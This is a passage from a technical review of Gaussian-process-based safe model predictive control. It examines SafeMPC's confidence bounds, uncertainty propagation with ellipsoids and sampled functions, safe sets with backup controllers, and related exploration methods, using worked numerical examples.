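In the experiments in both SafeMPC papers, Koller and colleagues set β = 2 instead of using either formula, on the grounds that the theoretical value "can be conservative". The safety theorem therefore does not cover those experiments. When R = λ, no choice of B would justify β = 2 at 95% confidence, because the formula computed from data gives 2.45 even with B = 0 and no data.

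The theorem in the 2019 paper has a weaker premise, requiring the intervals to hold only at a fixed number of inputs per time step, not everywhere. Koller and colleagues mention that treating the dynamics as random draws from the GP would be another way to satisfy it. But that does not justify β = 2 either. A pendulum run of 200 steps, with five planned inputs per step and two state components, involves 2,000 intervals. If each error is Gaussian, adding up the risks that each interval fails and keeping the total below 5% requires a β of about 4.2.

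They probably avoided the theoretical value of β because it can restrict the controller too much. In the worked example, one measurement of 0.5 at z = 0 and β = 2 let the controller move to z = 0.2 without risking a next state above 1. If B is 2, the formula computed from data gives β = 5.26. The upper edge at z = 0 is then 1.02, which is above the limit of 1, so the controller is not allowed even to repeat the measurement it just made.

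Still, Fiedler and colleagues show that the shortcut can be dangerous. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements from each, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP's mean. On average, the function left this interval at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the failures were concentrated in some of the functions. By their description, the measurements came from the interval between 0 and 1, while the check covered −2 to 2. A function that exceeds 2 far from the data would fail almost every time, whatever the noise, so part of the failure rate probably comes from extrapolation.

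They also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on one such function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe input. This is more direct evidence because SafeOpt chooses its own measurements and stays where its model predicts safety. However, the runs covered only one function, with a safety threshold just 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average. The rate also cannot be carried over to SafeMPC, which adds further margins when it predicts several steps ahead.

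Fiedler and colleagues propose running SafeOpt with the bound computed from data, and report that such bounds are often not much wider than the usual heuristic ones. That can be true only when B is small. In their test B is 10, so β is at least 10 and the intervals are at least five times as wide as with β = 2.

### Nobody knows the norm

A correct formula still needs a value for B, the bound on the RKHS norm of g. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive one from what they typically know about a machine. An engineer may know the largest possible friction force or how fast it can change with speed, but the RKHS norm depends on all the fine detail of g, weighted by the kernel. They also report that SafeOpt violated its constraints significantly when given too low a norm bound.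 The objection also applies to SafeMPC, because its theorem requires B too.

They instead base safety on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change from one point to another. If the noise never exceeds E and a measurement at z gives y, the function's value at any other point z′ must be within E + L·|z − z′| of y. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses only these limits to decide which points are safe and uses the GP only to choose among them. The designer can then tune β without affecting safety.

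In the worked example, the controller can move farther under the Lipschitz limits than under the GP's intervals. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, B = 2 implies that g changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the noise never exceeds 0.2, a measurement of 0.5 at z = 0 guarantees g(z) ≤ 0.7 + 2|z|, so the controller may go as far as 0.15. Under the GP's intervals with β = 5.26, it could not move at all. This agrees with the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, in which LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt with the rigorous bound on several classes of functions. The comparison depends on the noise having a hard limit, which Gaussian noise lacks. Lipschitz limits also don't account for any smoothness beyond the slope, so in several dimensions a controller needs measurements close to every point it is to use.

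The Lipschitz constant must also be obtained somehow, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Requiring this constant is more reasonable than requiring a norm bound, and it adds little for SafeMPC, since the 2018 version already uses a Lipschitz constant of g to predict over several steps. But in the SafeOpt test described above, they computed the constant from the true function and added 10%, which is not possible on a real machine.

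The other reply is to estimate B from data. Measurements can prove that a proposed B is too small. For example, if noise-free measurements a tenth of a length scale apart are 0 and 1, the norm must be at least 10. But no finite number of measurements can prove that B is large enough, because g could have a narrow spike between them. Estimating B therefore requires assuming that g behaves between the measurements much as it does at them, and the safety guarantee then depends on that assumption.

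Fiedler and colleagues reject estimated Lipschitz constants where every violation is unacceptable, because the measurements must already be safe before the estimate exists. The same objection applies to estimating B. SafeMPC can partly address this by collecting its first data with the backup controller, inside the safe set. But those data describe g where a model of it is least useful to the controller, and an estimate of B must hold for the whole operating region.

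### What a wrongly fitted kernel does

A bound on the norm is meaningful only for a particular kernel, because the kernel defines the norm. If the GP's signal standard deviation is half as large as it should be, the norm of g doubles, and a larger B can make up for the error. A wrong length scale can be a more serious problem. Suppose g is a single bump with the shape of a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1. The table gives the norm of g when the GP uses a different length scale.

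| Length scale of the GP | Norm of g |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 1.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 |
| 1.42 or more | infinite |

If the length scale is 42% too long, no value of B is large enough and the claim no longer applies. If it is ten times too short, a moderate increase in B is enough, at least in one dimension. In three dimensions, the norm of the corresponding bump would be about 19. A length scale that is too short also leaves σ large between measurements and slows exploration, but the claim can still hold with a larger B, so a designer in doubt should choose the shorter one.

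The usual ways of fitting a kernel do not account for this asymmetry. They choose the length scale that makes the available data most probable, and at first those data come from the safe set. If g is nearly linear there and changes faster outside, the fitted length scale will be too long in the region the controller is about to explore. Refitting during operation does not restore the guarantee, since the proof assumes a kernel fixed beforehand. Fiedler and colleagues point out that theory for kernels adapted during operation is only slowly emerging, and that existing optimisation methods for misspecified kernels may try unsafe inputs.

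The GP's standard deviation doesn't show whether the error bounds hold, because with a fixed kernel it doesn't depend on the measured values. The controller can compare each observed state with its predicted interval, but only after taking the step. If an observation lies outside the interval by more than the noise can explain, either at least one of the premises is wrong or the run is one of the rare ones in which δ allows the bounds to fail.

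## Predicting several steps ahead under uncertainty

If the GP's error bounds hold, a controller that has just measured its state can predict the next state for a given input to within β standard deviations in each component. When it plans a second step, it has only a region that contains the state, so its prediction must hold for every point in that region. The prior model may stretch the region, g may vary across it, and the second step adds its own GP error.

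The exact set of possible next states usually has no simple shape, because a nonlinear model distorts the region it is applied to. SafeMPC therefore encloses that set in an ellipsoid at every step, with enough margin to cover all the approximations. Each plan then gives a sequence of ellipsoids, one per step, that contain the true state as long as the GP's bounds hold.

### One step of the SafeMPC prediction

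The ellipsoid E(p, Q) is the set of states x with (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1. Its centre is p, and its semi-axis lengths are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Q. Suppose the state lies in E(p, Q) and the controller applies the input u, and let z̄ = (p, u). Koller and colleagues compute the next ellipsoid in five steps.

1. Linearise the prior model at the centre, so that h(x, u) ≈ h(z̄) + A(x − p), where A holds the derivatives of h with respect to the state.
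2. Map the ellipsoid through this linear model and add the GP's mean at the centre. The result is again an ellipsoid, E(h(z̄) + μ(z̄), A Q Aᵀ).
3. Bound everything the mapping leaves out. In component j the remaining error is at most βσⱼ(z̄) + L_g l + ½ L_∇h,ⱼ l², where l is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. The first term is the GP's error at the centre. The second allows for g being different elsewhere in the region, with L_g the Lipschitz constant of g. The third allows for the curvature of h, with L_∇h,ⱼ a Lipschitz constant of its gradient.
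4. Enclose the resulting box of errors in an ellipsoid. The smallest one has semi-axes √n times the half-widths of the box, where n is the number of state components.
5. Add the two ellipsoids. The set of all sums is generally not an ellipsoid, but one with shape matrix (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂ contains it for any c > 0. Koller and colleagues take c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂), which minimises the sum of the squared semi-axes.

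The controller then repeats the calculation from the new ellipsoid. At the start of a plan, it has measured the state, so Q and l are zero and only the GP's error bound remains. Since the error bounds hold jointly, with probability at least 1 − δ the true state lies in the corresponding ellipsoid at every step, provided the ellipsoids stay inside the permitted set X.

Ellipsoids suit an optimiser because a short formula can check whether one satisfies a linear constraint. But an ellipsoid that encloses a box is larger than the box, with 57% more area in two dimensions and nearly five times the volume in four. Both SafeMPC papers print step 4 with the half-widths in the shape matrix where their squares belong. As printed, the formula would turn a half-width of 0.04 in one dimension into 0.2.

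Finding l requires the largest eigenvalue of Q, which the controller computes iteratively inside the optimisation. In the 2019 paper, Koller and colleagues stop after n² iterations (four for the pendulum) because this seems accurate enough in practice. The proof does not strictly cover this shortcut, because a slightly low estimate would make the ellipsoids slightly too small.

### Using the slope of the GP's mean

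The 2018 method treats g as constant across the region and leaves all of its variation to the term L_g l. This is wasteful when the GP has already learned which way g slopes. The 2019 paper therefore adds a variant that linearises the GP's mean as well. If A_μ holds the derivatives of the mean, the mapped ellipsoid has shape matrix (A + A_μ) Q (A + A_μ)ᵀ, and the error in component j is at most

β(σⱼ(z̄) + L_σ,ⱼ l) + ½(L_∇h,ⱼ + L_∇μ,ⱼ) l².

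The controller can evaluate all the functions whose Lipschitz constants are needed here, namely the GP's standard deviation and the gradients of h and of the GP's mean. The method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the unknown g, one of the two constants that are hard to obtain on a real machine. It still needs the other, the norm bound inside β. But the GP's Lipschitz constants change with every measurement, so the controller has to keep them up to date.

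Koller and colleagues describe the variant only as potentially less conservative. This caution is justified because σ can rise steeply near a measurement. In the earlier example with a single measurement at z = 0, it rises by up to 0.88 per unit of distance. With β = 2, the variant must then allow 1.76 per unit, whereas a norm bound of 1 already limits the slope of g to 1.

### A worked example, with and without feedback

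Take a system with one state and the prior model h(x, u) = 1.2x + u. Let βσ be 0.04 and L_g be 0.1. The GP's σ would normally grow as a plan moves away from the data, but this example holds it constant for simplicity. The prior model is linear, so there is no curvature term, and in one dimension the ellipsoids are intervals, which add up without any waste. If the current interval has half-width w, the next has half-width

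1.2w + 0.04 + 0.1w = 1.3w + 0.04.

The controller will measure the state at every step and can correct for deviations, but this calculation treats its planned inputs as fixed. SafeMPC accounts for these corrections by planning with the input u + K(x − p), where K is a feedback gain that pulls the state back towards the centre p of the ellipsoid. The matrix A in the mapping then becomes A + BK, where B holds the derivatives of h with respect to the input.

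Feedback also increases the Lipschitz term in the error bound. The input now varies across the region, and g depends on the input, so the distance l has to include variation in both the state and the input. In one dimension, this multiplies the Lipschitz term by √(1 + K²). With K = −0.9, the factor from the prior model falls from 1.2 to 0.3, while the Lipschitz term rises from 0.1 to 0.135.

| Step | Half-width without feedback | Half-width with K = −0.9 |
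|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.247 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.362 | 0.070 |

Every plan has to end inside the safe set. If that set has half-width 0.25 and the last interval is centred in it, a plan without feedback can have at most four steps. With feedback, the interval's half-width never exceeds 0.071, so in this example uncertainty does not limit the plan's length.

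Without feedback, better data help only a little. Halving βσ to 0.02 would halve every number in the middle column but allow only one more step, because the sixth interval would have a half-width of 0.255. The growth factor of 1.3 comes from the prior model and L_g, which don't change as data are collected.

With K = −0.9, the feedback correction can reach about 0.063 in either direction, so the planned input must stay at least that far inside its limits. If the gain is too strong for the system, the feedback overcorrects. With K = −1.9, the half-width climbs towards 0.47, well outside the safe set. Koller and colleagues choose the gains before the controller starts, because optimising them together with the inputs was numerically difficult and took a lot of computation. Even with feedback, exploration on their pendulum was slightly worse with five-step plans than with four-step ones.

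*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) still uses ellipsoids with feedback, applying them to neural-network models. These networks predict Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so the method first truncates the noise to an ellipsoid. It then maps the region through a linearised model with feedback and adds a bound on the linearisation error, much as SafeMPC does.

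### Passing a Gaussian from step to step

Predicting several steps ahead takes less computation if we treat every predicted state as a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, as Hewing and colleagues do in their race-car controller.

The simplest method, which Koller and colleagues call mean-equivalent propagation, evaluates the GP at m and takes its mean and variance as those of the next state. This ignores S, so in the worked example the predicted uncertainty would stay at its one-step value. Hewing and colleagues use a better approximation, which linearises the model and sets the next covariance to A S Aᵀ plus the GP's variance. Moment matching computes the mean and covariance of the true next-state distribution and discards the rest of its shape. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses moment matching to check whether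 a backup controller could still recover from a state.

SafeMPC uses Gaussian approximations only to estimate cost or information, where an error cannot cause a violation. These approximations produce much smaller regions than the ellipsoids do, partly because the linearised version adds the variances from successive steps. Adding them is correct only if the GP's errors at those steps are independent, and they are not, because g is one fixed function.

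In the worked example without feedback, suppose β is 2, so σ is 0.02, and the GP's mean is zero. The table compares two standard deviations of the propagated Gaussian with the distance the state moves if g equals 0.04 everywhere, which the error bounds allow.

| Step | Two standard deviations | Deviation if g is always 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.146 |
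| 4 | 0.110 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.298 |

After five steps, the true deviation is more than twice the Gaussian margin. With a safe set of half-width 0.25, the Gaussian method would accept plans of up to seven steps and estimate a 1.6% risk that a seven-step plan ends outside the set. If the model error is instead drawn once from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02 and stays the same at every step, the risk is 33%.

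The right-hand column also gives the half-widths that the 2019 variant of SafeMPC would compute, because its Lipschitz terms vanish when σ is constant and the GP's mean is flat. So in this case the robust bound is exactly as wide as it needs to be. Replanning makes the Gaussian methods safer than the table suggests, since each new measurement of the state resets the prediction. They often work well for that reason, but the margin they compute doesn't measure the real risk.

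### Avoiding the chain of predictions

Uncertainty builds up because the controller feeds each prediction into the next. *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) avoids this by training GPs to predict several steps ahead directly. In its simulated lane change, a controller that propagated one-step predictions followed the path for only a few steps, then could not find a feasible plan because it overestimated the uncertainty.

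Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, object that predicting a state several steps ahead directly makes the regression problem more nonlinear and higher-dimensional. For a pendulum, a one-step model has three inputs, whereas a model of the state five steps ahead has seven, because that state depends on all five torques.

They propose keeping the one-step GP and sampling whole functions from it. The controller simulates the same planned inputs under each sampled model error g, and accepts a plan only if every simulated trajectory satisfies the constraints. Because g stays fixed within each simulation, the errors at successive steps keep the correct dependence on one another.

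SafeMPC lets g take its worst value at every step, whatever values it took earlier, though it does not assume that these errors are independent. This does not widen the predicted range when the system keeps stretching deviations in the same direction, because the worst error is then the same each time. When deviations change sign, however, the range becomes much too wide. With the gain of −1.9 from the worked example, a positive deviation becomes a negative one at the next step, so a steady error partly cancels itself. No single function within the assumed limits could then move the state by more than 0.05, yet the half-width approaches 0.47 with the 2018 formulas and 0.13 with the 2019 variant.

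### Drawing functions from a GP

A computer cannot store a random function at infinitely many points, but a simulation only needs its values along one trajectory. The controller draws a value of g at the first point, adds it to that simulation's data as if it had been measured without noise, and draws the value at the next point from the updated GP. These values have exactly the same joint distribution as if the controller had sampled the whole function first.

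During planning, the optimiser improves the trajectory in rounds. Prajapat and colleagues therefore condition each new draw on the values from earlier rounds, so that each simulation uses the same function in every round. They also draw the function's derivatives, which the optimiser needs, and discard any sample that leaves the GP's error bounds.

Their safety theorem applies to the problem of finding a plan that is safe for *every* function within the bounds, which no computer can solve. If such a plan exists at the start and ends in a suitable terminal set, carrying it out keeps the constraints satisfied for all time with the chosen probability. They don't prove this for a finite number of samples. They prove only that, as the number of samples goes to infinity, some sampled function comes arbitrarily close to the true function at any finite set of points, provided the true function lies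 within the bounds.

They compared three kinds of prediction on a simulated pendulum over 31 steps, using β = 2.5 and the same inputs for each. They used 200,000 functions sampled from the GP as a reference for the true uncertainty. The linearised Gaussian method gave regions that were far too small, the SafeMPC ellipsoids became far too large, and the regions from 20 sampled functions came close to the reference.

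The comparison is convincing about the Gaussian method but puts SafeMPC at a disadvantage, because the prior model in this test was zero and the GP had to learn all of the motion. In the 2018 formulas, the pendulum's whole movement then enters through L_g, which is at least 1 here. Enclosing the error box adds a factor of √2 at every step, so the region would grow more than 40,000-fold over 31 steps even if the dynamics did not stretch it at all. With a good prior model, the Lipschitz term has to cover much less of the motion. The reference also consists of samples from the same GP, so it cannot show whether the GP itself is wrong.

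In a second simulation, a car overtook other vehicles safely with 20 sampled functions and two rounds of optimisation per time step. The two rounds took a reported 64 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 60 milliseconds between steps, while a single round took 32 milliseconds. With 80 functions, even one round took 111 milliseconds, so at this speed the controller can consider a few dozen functions at most. These simulations left out the terminal set on which the safety theorem depends.

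### How many functions are enough

Twenty functions may describe the uncertainty well on average without any of them being close to the true function g. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) works out how many functions the controller needs so that, with high probability, at least one stays within a tolerance ε of g at every state and input. The paper assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of g, as SafeMPC does, but not that g is a random draw from the GP.

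The central step is a lower bound on the probability that a single sampled function is close enough:

q = exp(−(C + φ(ε))).

The number φ(ε) measures how rarely a function drawn from the GP's prior stays within ε of zero everywhere. The number C limits how far the GP's mean can be from g, in terms of the norm, and the controller can compute it from the data and the norm bound. If each sample is close with probability at least q, then N independent samples all miss with probability at most (1 − q)ᴺ. Keeping this below δ/2 requires

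N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − q).

The other half of δ covers the possibility that C is too small. If a single function has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being close enough and δ is 0.01, the controller needs about 5,300 functions.

The close function is unknown, so the plan has to be safe for all of the functions. It also needs a margin around each trajectory for the remaining error ε and any disturbance, which the method assumes is bounded. This margin grows with each step like the SafeMPC regions, at a rate set by a known Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, but it starts much smaller. With the growth factor of 1.3 from the worked example and no disturbance, an ε of 0.002 gives a margin of 0.018 after five steps, compared with a half-width of 0.362 when the whole error of 0.04 is propagated.

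Over long horizons, the growth factor must be close to 1 even when the remainder is small. In a simulated evasive lane change lasting 51 steps, Prajapat and colleagues reduced the factor to 1.0016 by combining feedback with a suitable way of measuring distance. The margin at the end is then about 53 times the margin after one step. With a factor of 1.3, it would be about two million times the margin after one step.

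Prajapat and colleagues computed the car's reachable region with 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions, at δ = 0.01. The region shrank as the number of functions rose, and with enough of them it fitted between the edges of the track. The SafeMPC ellipsoids were extremely wide after 14 steps and soon became too large to compute. Prajapat and colleagues describe feedback for their own margins but not for the ellipsoids, and in the worked example, whether the region grows or stays bounded depends on feedback. They also optimised the inputs on the true dynamics beforehand, so the test compares predictions, not complete controllers.

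The complete controller ran on a simulated pendulum with a tolerance of 0.002 and δ = 0.001. 70 functions were enough, which means each had roughly a 10% chance of being close to the truth everywhere. The pendulum came to rest upright without violating a constraint. One round of optimisation took about 105 milliseconds on a fast graphics processor, but the simulation's time step was 15 milliseconds, so the controller was about seven times too slow for a real pendulum of this kind.

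The guarantee in these tests is also weaker than the theorem's, because Prajapat and colleagues estimated φ(ε) by counting how many sampled functions stayed within ε of the GP's mean. That count is uncertain, especially when such functions are rare. The required number of functions, N, also rises very steeply as the tolerance ε shrinks. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5 in three dimensions, their rate implies that halving ε multiplies the logarithm of N by about 2.3, so N could rise from 150 to 100,000. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also enforces constraints on sampled dynamics, acknowledges that its worst-case number of samples can be large.

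The scheme is also limited for exploration because it draws its functions once, from data collected beforehand, and never adds new measurements to the GP. During operation it only discards functions whose predictions are too far from what the system did, so it cannot refine its model beyond the functions it started with. The discarding rule never removes the close function, which lets Prajapat and colleagues prove that if a plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step, with probability at least 1 − δ.

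*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) does update the GP during operation. It intersects all the error bounds computed so far, as SafeOpt does, and requires each plan to be safe for every function within those bounds. Its implementation also replaces this infinite set of functions with samples.

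## The safety trajectory and the guarantee it gives

The regions contain the true state for only the next few steps. To keep the system safe after that, SafeMPC requires every plan to end in the safe set. This set is a polytope inside the permitted set X where the backup controller can keep the system within its constraints forever. For a car, Koller and colleagues suggest a simple linear controller that keeps it near the centre of the lane at low speed.

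### The planning problem

At each time step the controller measures the state and takes that single point as the region R₀. It then searches for T inputs, each with a preset feedback correction, that minimise a cost under four conditions:

- each region Rᵢ₊₁ is the ellipsoid predicted from Rᵢ under the planned input;
- the regions R₁ to R_T₋₁ lie in X;
- all inputs lie in U, including every feedback correction that could occur;
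- the last region, R_T, lies in the safe set.

The resulting plan is the safety trajectory. The cost can be anything, because the safety argument never uses it.

To check these conditions, the optimiser uses the fact that an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q satisfies a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b exactly when

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b.

The square root is how far the centre must stay from the limit. The same formula applies to the inputs, with KQKᵀ in place of Q.

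The one-dimensional system from the last section shows how far out such plans can start. Its prior model is 1.2x + u, the GP's error bound is 0.04, L_g is 0.1 and the feedback gain is −0.9. Suppose the GP's mean is zero, the state must stay between −1 and 1, the input must stay between −0.25 and 0.25, and the safe set runs from −0.25 to 0.25. A one-step plan starting at x must satisfy 1.2x − 0.25 + 0.04 ≤ 0.25, so it can start no farther than 0.38 from zero. The table gives the limit for longer plans.

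| Steps in the plan | Farthest state with a safe return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.71 |

With five steps, the controller can work in a region nearly three times as wide as the safe set. More generally, the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the set in which plans end can be small and simple, because planning enlarges the region in which the system is provably safe.

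### What happens when there is no new plan

The algorithm keeps a list of T control laws and always applies the first. At the start, all T entries are the backup controller. At every step, the algorithm tries to solve the planning problem. If it succeeds, the new plan replaces the list. If it fails, the algorithm deletes the entry it has just used and adds the backup controller to the end.

Suppose the optimiser finds a four-step plan at step 10 and then fails repeatedly. The controller applies the rest of that plan at steps 11, 12 and 13. By step 14 the state is in the safe set, and the backup controller runs until the optimiser finds a new plan. Throughout, the controller still measures the state and corrects deviations from the old plan.

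In a cart-pole simulation, where a cart balances a pole, a controller with chance constraints but no return plan failed in 10% to 88% of runs. Koller and colleagues think some of these failures happened because the controller had no fallback when the optimiser found no solution.

### The proof

The proof shows by induction that if the controller carried out the list and then used the backup controller forever, the system would always satisfy its constraints.

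The property holds at the start because the state is in the safe set. Suppose it holds at some step. If the optimiser finds a new plan at the next step, the plan's regions contain the true state, obey the constraints and end in the safe set, so the new list has the property. If the optimiser finds no plan, the controller continues with the rest of a list that already had the property. The property therefore holds at every step, and the controller always has a safe input to apply.

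All of this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because it relies only on the GP's joint error bounds.

Joint validity also explains why the controller can still follow an old plan after the GP has changed. New data can shift the GP's mean and raise β, so a plan that passed the safety check under the earlier model might fail it under the updated one. But the earlier bounds were correct and g has not changed, so the plan is still safe. For the same reason, the controller doesn't have to update the GP at every step. In the 2019 experiments, Koller and colleagues updated it only after each run of n steps, which in theory requires a β that covers n times as many predictions per update.

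The theorem does not show that the planning problem stays solvable, a property called recursive feasibility. The obvious new plan is the rest of the old one plus one step of the backup controller. That extra step keeps the *true* state safe, but the planning problem requires the whole predicted ellipsoid, with all its margins, to fit into the safe set one step later, and it may not fit. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, predictive safety filters, which use a similar return plan to correct another controller's inputs, do have recursive feasibility if the system can always remain in the set where plans end. Koller and colleagues name the nonlinearity of their problem as one obstacle to proving recursive feasibility for their method.

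So the controller could spend most of its time in fallback without violating the theorem. It could even stay in the safe set forever and learn nothing about the rest of the state space.

### Error bounds and the safe set

The proof works with any error bound that holds at all states, inputs and times, so a designer can replace the faulty formula for β without changing the rest of the proof. Jagdt and colleagues, for example, add terms to their bound for the part of g that a finite set of features cannot represent. If the bound is wrong, falling back on the old plan gives less protection than it seems to, because the rest of that plan also relies on a GP bound. Only the backup controller, once the state is in the safe set, works without the GP.

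The safe set is harder to justify, because designing a controller that keeps a system inside a known region seems to require knowing the system's dynamics, which are unknown here. Koller and colleagues concede that such a set is difficult to find in general, and their experiments do not show how to find one. In the 2018 pendulum test, they designed the backup controller from the approximate model but took the safe set from the pendulum's true region of attraction, the states from which that controller brings it upright. In 2019, they also used the true dynamics to design the controller. The tests therefore show how well SafeMPC explores when it is given a safe set and a backup controller.

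The best argument for assuming a backup controller and a safe set at the start is that a small safe set needs only a crude model. In the worked example, the backup controller u = −0.9x keeps the state between −0.25 and 0.25 as long as |g| stays at or below 0.175 on that interval, and 0.175 is more than four times the GP's error bound of 0.04. Many machines already have a controller that holds them steady near one operating point. Newer work often makes the same assumption. For instance, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* still assumes an initial backup controller and an invariant set, which the system never leaves under that controller.

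The 2018 paper requires the safe set itself to be invariant, which rules out many simple shapes, such as a box of positions and velocities. A cart at the right-hand edge of the box that is still moving right leaves the box at the next step, however hard it brakes. The 2019 paper therefore lets the state leave the safe set under the backup controller, provided it always stays in X. The induction still works because it relies only on the constraints being satisfied.

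But the 2019 condition omits the requirement that the backup controller's inputs lie in U, which δ-safety requires and the 2018 condition includes. Restoring it is simple, though it is slightly more demanding than in 2018 because the inputs must now stay in U along the whole backup path, not just inside the safe set.

### Constraints, noise and the optimiser

SafeMPC assumes that the constraints are known polytopes. The free space in an empty lane is a polytope, but a parked car makes that space non-convex, so it is no longer one. A designer who knows where the car is can choose a smaller polytope beside it, but this isn't possible for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings.

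Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, study the opposite case, with known dynamics and unknown constraints. A state is safe if an unknown function q is at least zero there, and a GP learns q from noisy measurements. The controller enters only states where the lower confidence bound on q is at least zero, and takes measurements where the confidence interval is at least ε wide. Each such measurement brings a minimum amount of information. The information capacity limits the total, so exploration must end, after at most n measurements, where

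n ≤ 8 β² γₙ / (ε² log(1 + 1/λ²)).

Unlike SafeMPC's theorem, this one guarantees that the controller learns something. It also allows any measurement point that is uncertain enough, which suits a moving system better than always requiring the most uncertain point. The number of measurements in the guarantee is very large, about 31,000 when the noise level and ε are both 0.1, β is 3 and the capacity is 20 nats. Neither theorem covers a robot whose dynamics and constraints are both unknown.

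SafeMPC's dynamics are also deterministic. If Gaussian gusts of wind pushed the system at every step, a strong enough gust would eventually carry it out of any bounded region, so no controller could be δ-safe for all time. Koller and colleagues say they avoid random systems because it is difficult to design a safe set for them. Disturbances with a known limit are much easier to handle, because the designer can add that limit to the error bound at every step and choose a backup controller that tolerates it.

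To handle noise in the measured state, the 2019 paper proposes starting each plan from a region that contains the true state. This is not enough when the plan uses feedback, because the controller also corrects for the measured deviation, which includes the noise, at every later step. In the worked example, a measurement error of up to 0.03 changes the feedback correction by up to 0.027. With this margin added at each step, the predicted half-width settles at about 0.12 instead of 0.07. The controller could still return to a safe set of half-width 0.25, but from a smaller region.

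Finally, any plan the optimiser returns must satisfy the conditions. If the optimiser misses a valid plan or runs out of time, the controller only falls back unnecessarily. If it returns a plan that slightly violates a constraint, the controller may carry out an unsafe plan. A designer can prevent this by recomputing the ellipsoids for the finished plan with exact eigenvalues and rejecting the plan if any inequality fails. This check takes far less computation than the optimisation, but it cannot detect a Lipschitz constant that is too small, because the recomputed regions would also be too small.

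### Safe regions with no way back

The requirement to return to the safe set can exclude states that are safe. In the pendulum experiments, X is the whole state space, so no angle is forbidden, and a pendulum hanging straight down would stay there indefinitely. SafeMPC still never lets the pendulum fall, because beyond a certain angle the limited torque cannot stop the fall, and no plan of a few steps would end in the safe set around the upright position.

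Koller and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it keeps the pendulum stable without any explicit constraint. It is a serious limitation for someone who wants to learn the dynamics, because the controller never collects data near the hanging position, however long it runs.

A designer who knows that hanging is safe can simply supply a second safe set with its own backup controller. Each plan must then end entirely inside one of the two sets, and the same induction still works. But if the motor cannot lift the pendulum again, letting it fall is irreversible. The order of exploration then matters, because a controller that only maximized expected information might let the pendulum fall early and lose the chance to explore the upright region.

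If the designer does not know, the controller would have to enlarge the safe set from data. One way is to add every state from which it has found a safe return. This allows shorter plans later, but it does not help with the hanging pendulum, because every state added this way has a path back to the original set.

The other way is to use the GP to prove that a larger set is invariant. In the worked example, the largest input can keep the state between −S and S if |g| never exceeds 0.25 − 0.2S there. For S = 1, that limit is 0.05. Once the GP's bounds show that |g| is at most 0.04 over the whole permitted range, that range becomes a safe set, and the controller no longer has to return to the middle. Five-step plans from the original set reached only 0.71.

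Enlarging the safe set in this way is enough for regions next to the explored one, because the controller can measure at the border, extend the set a little and continue from there. It does not help with a distant region that the system can reach only through states with no return, since the proof needs data from a place the controller is not allowed to visit. The GP's uncertainty in that region stays close to its initial value unless the prior model or the kernel carries enough information across the gap. Another drawback is that the enlarged set depends on the GP's bounds, so the backup controller no longer works independently of them.

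*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) uses a more flexible definition for systems with discrete states whose safety changes over time. A state is safe only if the system can move from it into the next step's safe set. The system does not need to be able to return to where it started, so it could make a one-way move, but only into a region already classified as safe.

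### Exploring without a backup controller

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, do without a backup controller and allow a prior model that is zero everywhere. They assume a known control barrier function instead. This is a function b of the state that is at least zero exactly on the safe set, and for every state some permitted input must achieve

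db/dt ≥ −α(b) + ε.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and ε is a positive margin. Therefore, at the boundary, where b is zero, some input makes b rise at a rate of at least ε. In the cruise-control example, b is the distance to the car in front minus 1.8 times the speed.

SafeMPC requires the designer to know which input is safe, but only in a small region, whereas the assumption here requires knowing that a safe input exists throughout a possibly large region, without knowing which one it is. This is plausible for a car, because a designer can be confident that braking works before knowing how strongly. For an unfamiliar machine, finding such a function may be as hard as finding a backup controller.

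A GP learns the dynamics and gives a lower and an upper bound on db/dt for each input. Of the inputs whose *lower* bound is at least −α(b) + ε/2, the controller picks the one closest to the input its task calls for. If no input meets this condition, it applies the input with the highest *upper* bound for a short time Δt, measures the state's rate of change and updates the GP. Methods for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, use the same optimistic rule.

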